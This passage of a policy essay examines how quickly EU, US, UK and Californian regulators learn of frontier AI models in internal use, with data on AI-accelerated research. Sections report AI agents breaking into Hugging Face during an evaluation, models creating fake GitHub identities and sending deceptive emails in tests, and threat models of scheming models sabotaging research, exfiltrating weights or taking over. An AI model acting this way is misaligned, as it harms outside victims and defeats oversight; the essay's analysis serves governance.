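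OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The October column below and the March figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The August figures come from OpenAI's September report.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
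| Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The success rates overstate the models' improvement by an unknown amount, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the rate would have risen even with the same model. The value of agent use roughly quadrupled in two months while running time less than doubled, so researchers were probably using more expensive models or using them more intensively, as well as running more of them. Value and running time don't measure the quality of the work.

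Results also vary widely around the averages. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would in theory have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents.

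Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, although the figure relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

Internal versions often have looser safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, but in 2025 Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of how carefully companies controlled them. There is now some evidence of both looser and tighter control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models in its July cybersecurity tests ran with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure what they could do. OpenAI also gave the models a larger reasoning budget than its customers can buy, sometimes far larger. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI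 risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

Companies can also restrict a model before release. On 7 August OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined the model to more secure research systems. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the lost computing power went to other models. A supervisor that restricted a single model might likewise control that model while the company's research continued at nearly the same scale on others. That may be enough if the danger comes from the particular model, but probably not if it comes from the overall pace of research.

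### How much progress fits into the lag

If a company uses its newest model to speed up research, it could produce a better model sooner and use that to speed up research again. The company could then make more and more progress during a supervisor's information lag, even if the lag stayed the same number of days. If research runs at s times its earlier pace, the company makes as much progress in a lag of L days as it previously made in sL days.

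The best estimate of s comes from METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, the average lag of 75.5 days under quarterly reporting would cover about 143 days of progress at the old pace, or between 113 and 211 days across the confidence interval.

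METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7, which would stretch the 75.5 days to 130.

So far this is only a faster pace. Progress compounds only if the pace keeps rising, and that adds surprisingly little within a single reporting cycle. If the pace of research doubled every year, then over the longest quarterly lag, 121 days, the company would make as much progress as in 136 days at its starting pace. If the pace doubled every 90 days, it would make 200 days' worth. A schedule that nobody updates is a larger problem. If somebody had judged a maximum lag of 121 days acceptable in October 2025, the same lag a year later would cover about 230 days of progress at the October 2025 pace, on METR's estimate.

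There are good reasons to doubt that s is as high as 1.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper. The benchmarks, like METR's time-horizon tasks, are also well specified, so gains on them may not carry over to open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that agents still struggle with such research, though its authors call the result tentative and plan to enlarge their sample.

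Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that three of four measures of capability had sped up compared with a straight trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the unusually strong results of Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors. Anthropic might also have used far more computing power for training, since the model cost about five times as much to use. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic as a whole, but they thought other factors had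 probably contributed in late 2025.

Anthropic's own index allows a rough check. If Claude had done its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, AI must also have sped up the work that people led, or made possible experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Both are plausible, and OpenAI reports more experiments per researcher, though its computing power also grew. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

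METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that its survey asking staff how much faster they work provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the fact that people are bad at estimating such things.

The evidence probably supports a moderate speed-up, mostly due to AI, but does not yet support an explosive one. Even a moderate speed-up can cross a threshold, and Anthropic's August risk report, which assessed the models the company had on 15 July, shows how long that can take to be reported. On 5 November, 113 days after that date, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning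 threshold.

A different reporting schedule would not have removed most of that delay, because much of the relevant information was in the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic said the true figure could be higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private text. Anyone with the full report could have seen in August how close the company was to a factor of two.

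### Harm that does not wait for release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests shortly before release come too late for several of the worst risks. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because it can hardly injure its buyers until then, but an AI model can do harm while only its developer has it.

Theft is the clearest example of a risk that begins before a model is put to use. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without any of its developer's safeguards. METR points out that a company can stop using a model but cannot so easily remove the risk of theft, because the weights can be stolen even when nobody is using them. The AI Frontiers article adds that a foreign government has most to gain from stealing a model early, before competitors can buy access to something similar.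 The risk therefore begins during training or when it ends, so a supervisor that hears of a model on its first day of internal use has already missed part of the dangerous period.

Employees might also misuse a model, for ideological reasons or for gain, while it has fewer safeguards than the public version. Testing before release comes too late if the misuse has already happened. METR also thought the public would not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Stix and colleagues go further and worry that a company whose internal models greatly accelerate its own research could gather enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions, without outsiders knowing until late.

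The remaining risk is loss of control. An AI agent might pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and METR says it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. This could happen even during training. Stix and colleagues concentrate on scheming, in which a system hides such goals and pursues them strategically. If a company used a scheming model to build or test the next one, the successor might inherit the problem, and the staff checking for it might be relying on the scheming model. How likely today's models are to behave this way is much less certain than the possibility of theft, so this part of the case is weaker for readers who think scheming is improbable.

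However, most people who might misuse a model cannot reach it before release. METR concedes that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. A few thousand employees, whom the company can identify and monitor, are also less dangerous than hundreds of millions of strangers. AI Frontiers calls the period of internal use good because much of the testing happens then, and suggests using it to let security firms repair weaknesses before criminals get similar tools. Secrecy also has some value, since thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know about.

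This reply is convincing about misuse by customers. It is weaker on theft, because a single stolen copy could be enough to cause harm. It is also weaker on loss of control, where the number of agents and their permissions matter more than the number of people with access. OpenAI's agents already work several times as many hours as its researchers. The benefits of a long internal period also don't depend on keeping the supervisor uninformed. A company could tell a supervisor about a model in confidence on the first day and still spend six months testing it, although each person who knows about the model makes a leak slightly more likely.

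### The July 2026 break-in, by date

Even testing a model can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | Activity that later leads to the break-in begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
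| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face announces later that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week" |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, having already reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
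| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

The accounts differ on some of these dates. Hugging Face's analysis puts the intrusion between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The one-day difference may only reflect that OpenAI counted from events inside its own systems. The disagreement about when OpenAI knew its agent was responsible is more important. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that the company realized this on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's report puts the discovery four days later.

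OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to learn that its agents were behind it, according to the company's dates, or eight days according to the dates from Reuters' sources. The earlier calculation leaves out this delay because it assumes that a company knows its own situation on the reference date. For a fast-moving incident, the information lag also has to include the time the company takes to detect the incident. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten that detection time.

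Once OpenAI had its evidence, it acted quickly. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If it knew on 16 July, the response took four days. By contrast, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the information early and spent months deciding. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

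Law enforcement first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains. An authority therefore knew about the main attack within eight days of its start, and the public learned the source on the thirteenth day. It remains unclear when OpenAI first told an authority. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

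If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no outside victim to report it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

In that evaluation, the two models were being tested, not used for OpenAI's ordinary work. A duty to inform that began only with internal deployment might therefore not have covered the research prototype, the more capable of the two, on 8 July.

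## Telling governments at release or shortly before it

A company may have to tell the European Union about a new model during training, before anyone tests or uses it. The EU can therefore learn that a model exists well before release, contrary to the common complaint that governments hear of AI models only at release. The complaint is more accurate about what the model can do. In the United States and Britain, no national rule guarantees that an authority hears of a model even at release, though companies often choose to tell one.

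### Notice during training

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly its term for frontier models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 52* of the Act currently requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

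Companies reserve computing power before a large training run starts, so they can usually estimate well in advance how many operations it will use. The passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this planning as a reason for the early deadline. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

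Even a company that did not foresee crossing the threshold would have to give notice during training. Suppose a run uses 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days. The model passes the 10^25 threshold on day 9, and the notice is due by day 23, 67 days before training ends. If the run were ten times larger, the model would pass the threshold on the first day and the notice would be due by day 15. The information lag, measured from the start of internal use, is negative because the notice arrives before internal use begins.

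The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. The company may also argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The article doesn't require test results or the date when staff will begin using the model.

It is also unclear whether a company must notify the European Commission of a model it never intends to sell in Europe. On its help desk for the Act, the Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Its *General FAQ* refers more narrowly to models "to be placed on the EU market", which would leave out a model that a company keeps for its own research. The Commission can classify such a model on its own initiative, but only if it learns of it some other way.

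### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detailed deadlines are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), an EU code drafted by independent experts. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

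A signatory must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. If every step, including the notification, takes the maximum time allowed, the AI Office gets the framework about seven weeks after the company learns that its model will pass the threshold.

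The framework describes a company's procedures rather than a particular model, but it must include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. This estimate is a leading indicator, and the Call Report has no equivalent. The estimate is limited, however, because the company defines the tiers and may give a wide range.

The AI Office gets its first full account of a model's abilities and risks in the Model Report, which is due by the time the company puts the model on the market. A company acting in good faith may take another 15 business days if it immediately sends an interim report that justifies the risks. If staff used the model for 42 days before release, the full report may arrive as late as day 63 of its use.

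Each Model Report also gives some warning about the next model. The company must outline how it plans to develop the current model over the following six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, and how more advanced models may differ. It must update the reports on its most capable released models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. A supervisor who reads these outlines carefully might expect a new internal model months before that model's own report arrives. But the outlines need only be "high-level", and the Code allows for the possibility that the company's plans may change.

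### Reporting incidents

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

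The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much time the Code's five-day deadline allows. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so the deadline would have been 25 July, 17 days after the main attack began. If Reuters' sources are right that the company knew on 16 July, the deadline would have been 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public. In either case, OpenAI could have complied with the Code even if Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, first read the news in a blog post.

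The reporting duty is vaguer for companies outside the Code, such as Meta. The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. Meta could therefore dispute whether an event was reportable at all, as well as how soon it had to report it.

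### Does internal use count?

The Act can be read as either covering or exempting models that only the company's own staff use. Under Recital 97, also in the preamble, a developer has duties once it places a model on the market. The recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the model must not pose systemic risk, so a frontier model cannot qualify for the exemption.

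A company could still argue that it needs no exemption, because a model no outsider has received was never on the market and so the duties don't apply to it.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on earlier work by Matteo Pistillo, argue that the Act would still cover most internal deployments of frontier models. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's own use. According to the recital, a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Staff who use a model for real work normally connect it to tools, code and company data, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper also doubt that the exemption for scientific research would apply, since a company that uses a model to speed up work on its next commercial model is doing product research.

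If this reading is right, the Model Report is due on the first day of internal use. Kwon and Casper don't draw that conclusion, and they write elsewhere in the paper that the AI Office mainly receives the framework for internal-only systems, because the Model Report is due only when a model is placed on the market. Their second statement probably describes how companies behave today, while the first describes what the law may require.

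The argument has two weak points. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. The argument also depends on a company putting the system into service in the EU, so a developer that let only its Californian staff use a new model could say it had done nothing in Europe.

The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. A model that maintains the servers behind a public chatbot might well meet this test, but one that only designs experiments for its successor might not, even though it may be more dangerous. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

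### What the AI Office can enforce

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only talk to companies informally until August 2026. It can now compel them to answer, and it sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining that power. The European Commission still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and plans to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

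These powers make the early notice much more useful, because once the office knows that a model exists, it can ask what the company's tests have found and request access to run its own. But if the company argues that the Act doesn't cover the model until release, the office may have to win that argument first. Some of the office's strongest remedies would also do little about internal use, because restricting sales, withdrawing a model or recalling it affects only customers. An order to reduce the risk could apply to internal use as well.

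The office also needs people to read what arrives. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, advises the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. With so few staff to read reports, that is probably also the best way to keep the decision lag short.

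### From planned training to the last 30 days

The US government once intended to ask just as early. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring these companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. A run planned far enough ahead would have appeared in two reports before it began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

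His own order, Executive Order 14409, came 17 months later. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it asks several agencies to design a voluntary framework around advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The public usually gets the model later still, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

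The order doesn't mention internal use. Its first step could still produce an early warning, because a company might ask about a model before staff start working with it. But when officials presented the finished framework in August, they encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

This means that the government learns about a model late in its internal use before release. A company that offers the full 30 days informs the government 30 days before the first release to partners, however long staff have already used the model. Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least 42 days before its announcement, so a full review would have begun no earlier than day 12 of internal use. If staff had used a model for six months before release, the review would begin after about five months. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a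 company that offers only two days still counts as taking part.

A month may be enough for testing. METR needs one to two weeks for its standard test, which leaves at least 16 days to interpret the results and decide. The earlier examples allowed 44 days for reading and deciding, which would not fit in a month.

### A limit on staff access

One part of the unpublished framework affects internal use. Axios reports that during the review, the company would limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and keep detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own use of a frontier model while officials evaluate it.

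If so, the rule is unusual because it restricts internal deployment without requiring anyone to report it. It would apply only in the last month before release and only to companies that volunteer. It might even discourage early contact, because a company that submits a model for 30 days loses some of the model's help with research during that time. The limit may also be narrower than it sounds, since "limited" could mean that fewer staff have access or could apply only to the copy under review. Outsiders cannot check the wording.

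They cannot check which models the framework covers either. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but people briefed on it told Axios that it defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The capability threshold is secret, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a company may not know it has built a covered model until it asks.

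### A voluntary scheme with pressure behind it

The order of 2 June explicitly rules out a mandatory licence, but Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the law and national security publication Lawfare. Conner had explained the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, based on what happened in the weeks after the order.

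On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly. Officials then began deciding which organisations got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

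Conner argues that the government now sets the standard, chooses the early users and influences the release date, and that a company that refuses to cooperate has seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

The description seems fair for releases. Critics with different politics reached it independently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), for example, called the scheme involuntary licensing in June. It is less clear that the government meant the export controls as a threat. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

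This kind of pressure gives companies a strong reason to contact the government before releasing a model, but no reason to mention one they don't plan to release. It also makes keeping a model internal somewhat more attractive. The export controls on Fable may have been an exception. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, they might also have delayed internal use. One possible reason is that US export rules can treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export.

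### Testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release under agreements with their developers. In 2024, it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. Because the institute has no statutory powers, the company decides whether to hand over a model, which version to provide, and when. It could give testers a model on the first day of internal use.

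The institute can test models in depth. In tests in July 2026, it found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, Nolan reports. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. A company might not have noticed these actions, and if it had, it might well have left them out of its written summary.

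The tests also caused the incident. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it is now building stricter network controls and real-time monitoring. A government that tests models earlier will need such controls even more, because nobody will yet know well how those versions behave.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined EU and US rules as they stood in January 2026, five months before Executive Order 14409. They identified three gaps through which internal deployment can escape oversight: unclear scope, assessment at a single point in time, and unequal information between companies and regulators.

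Unclear scope is a serious problem in Europe, where whether the rules cover a research-only model depends on how a court would read a recital. The problem is worse at the US federal level, where the threshold is secret and the framework is unpublished. The British institute has no legal right to anything, so it has no legal scope to dispute.

In the American review, officials study one version of a model during one window, and the order does not provide for another review when the company later gives the model new tools. Asking for a version close to release makes it more likely that customers will get the model that officials tested, but it also gives officials less warning. Avoiding this trade-off would take at least two tests, one of an early version and one of the final version.

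The EU's Code handles change better, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, computing power or access to tools. They must also update the Model Report when the model's abilities or uses change materially. But the company decides which changes are material. Ten changes that each lengthen the tasks a model can complete by 5 per cent would together lengthen them by 63 per cent, and the company might reasonably consider each one too small to report.

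According to Kwon and Casper, a regulator needs to know a model's computing power, abilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but often has no right to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. They contrast this with US nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with real-time data, and with drug trials, where the Food and Drug Administration receives the plans before testing begins.

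Article 52 partly solves this circular problem. When a company notifies the AI Office of a model, the office knows to ask about it, and the company supplies the fact that puts the model in the stricter category. Kwon and Casper give this little weight, perhaps because the notice contains so little about the model's abilities. The problem remains for models that the company does not intend to place on the EU market, and Executive Order 14409 does nothing to solve it.

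Clearer drafting would not remove these gaps entirely. Staff who use a model for research are also testing it, so a rule that covered every such use would burden ordinary experiments, but if research were exempt, a company could describe almost any internal use as research. Detailed reports would also contain trade secrets that a thief or competitor would want. Kwon and Casper think other industries have shown that confidential reporting can work, but a government would need secure facilities and expert staff to handle the reports.

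### The case against delaying release

Another objection is that reviews before release could make the most serious risks worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back the public version while staff keep using the internal one widens the gap between the two versions.

Like Stix and colleagues, the essay warns that an internally used model with the wrong goals could pass them on to the successor it helps build. Even if the harm comes only after the successor's release, testing just before release may be too late, partly because a very capable successor might pretend to be safe. Meanwhile, the public underestimates what AI can do because it uses older models, and a small group has sole access to the best ones.

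The gap grows with the delay. If internal models keep improving at the rate of METR's time horizon, which doubles every 129 days, the length of the tasks they can handle grows by about 17 per cent while the public waits 30 days. Mythos Preview was still unreleased four months after staff began using it, and at the same rate, task length would grow by about 90 per cent in that time.

The essay gives several reasons why delaying a model's release might help. Delay probably reduces the near-term risk that someone uses the model to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also keeps competitors from using the model to speed up their own research. And a government that learns to delay releases might later learn to delay internal use. The essay tentatively concludes that governments should avoid delaying release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

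One reader accepted most of the argument but replied that its natural lesson is to slow development and internal deployment, because a takeover by an internally deployed model is by far the greater danger. On this view, a pre-release review comes too late, and the remedy is to intervene earlier, not to drop the review.

The objection is much stronger against rules that make a company wait, such as a 30-day review, than against a duty to inform. The notification under Article 52 takes place alongside training and need not delay a release, and the Code lets a company finish its full Model Report after release. The essay lists the AI Act among the policies that could widen the gap, but that concern applies more to the Act's testing and security duties than to its notification duty.

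The framework's limit on staff access would also partly address the objection, because the company would lose some use of the model while the public waited. The limit would narrow the gap less if the company moved its research to other models, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted Astra in August.

### When each clock starts

The table leaves out the state laws of California and New York, which require periodic reports on internal use.

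| Regime | Event that starts the clock | Deadline | Binding or voluntary | Internal use covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, notification | Model passes 10^25 operations, or company learns that it will | 2 weeks | Binding | Notice usually precedes it; doubtful for models not meant for the EU market |
| EU Code, safety framework | Notification to the Commission | 4 weeks, and at least 2 weeks before release; copy to AI Office within 5 business days | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Company procedures only |
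| EU Code, Model Report | Placing the model on the EU market | Same day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Disputed |
| EU Code, incident report | Company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes for models within the Act; disputed for models never released |
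| US proposal under Executive Order 14110 (never in force) | Plan to train above 10^26 operations within 6 months | Next quarterly report | Would have been binding | Notice would usually have preceded it |
| US Executive Order 14409 and August 2026 framework | Planned release to trusted partners | Access for up to 30 days beforehand | Voluntary, under pressure | Only a reported limit on staff access during review |
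| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the company | None in law | Voluntary | Only if the company agrees |

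## Periodic reports on internal use

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report regularly on the risks of models that only their own staff use. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers even models that a company never intends to release. One sentence of the statute mostly determines how early the state learns of such a model, and it leaves the important choices to the company.

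### Who must report, and what

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a short report at release. Only large ones must file reports on internal use, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

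Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects the weights of unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

The public learns about a particular model at release. By the day a company makes a new or substantially modified model available to others, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing or development does not count as release, so a company can work with testers for months without publishing a report.

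A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer picks and explains to Cal OES in writing.

### What the wording leaves open

A company that has not assessed a new model has nothing to summarize. SB 53 sets no date by which a company must assess a model, so any such duty has to come from the company's own framework. That framework must explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". A company that promises in its framework to assess every model before wide internal use has to keep that promise. It can also promise less, since the law sets no minimum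 standard for the framework, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out.

The assessment also covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. A finding that AI had doubled a company's pace of research would probably not count as an assessment of catastrophic risk unless the company linked it to such an incident.

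Even a company that assesses its models promptly can hold the results until its next summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. Anthropic could have complied with the law by sending California a summary on 1 April, exactly three months after the law took effect, or on 23 February, the day before internal use began. If it sent its first summary on 1 April and included this model, California learned of the model on day 36 of internal use, six days before the public did. If it sent a summary on 23 February, the next was due around 23 May, 46 days after the public announcement.

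SB 53 also has no reference date, so it sets no filing delay. If each summary covers every assessment up to the day the company sends it, the information lag from a quarterly schedule averages 45.5 days, a month less than for the Call Report. If the summary leaves out the last 30 days so that the company has time to write it, the average lag is about the same as for the Call Report. A company that chose to report every six months would double the average to 91 days, even without a filing delay. A summary would then arrive during a 42-day internal deployment 23 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent on a quarterly schedule. A court would have to decide whether six months is "reasonable", because the statute doesn't give Cal OES the power to reject the schedule.

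The same sentence ends with the phrase "written updates, as appropriate". If these are updates about risk, a company may have to tell the state about a new model between summaries. But the phrase directly follows the words about communicating the schedule, so it more naturally means that a company must tell Cal OES when the schedule changes.

The company decides almost everything that goes into a summary. The law lists four items for an incident report, including the date and whether the incident involved internal use. It has no such list for summaries, so a summary doesn't have to name the model or give the day staff started using it, and a single paragraph might be enough to comply.

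Nobody outside the company has to check that paragraph. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, but does not require it to review the summaries. The state may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this provision doesn't cover the summaries. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For now, the closest thing to an independent check is the law's protection for employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general.

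California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. One creates a class of state-approved verification organisations, and the other creates a register of auditors, which starts in 2029. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to have an audit.

### What companies have filed

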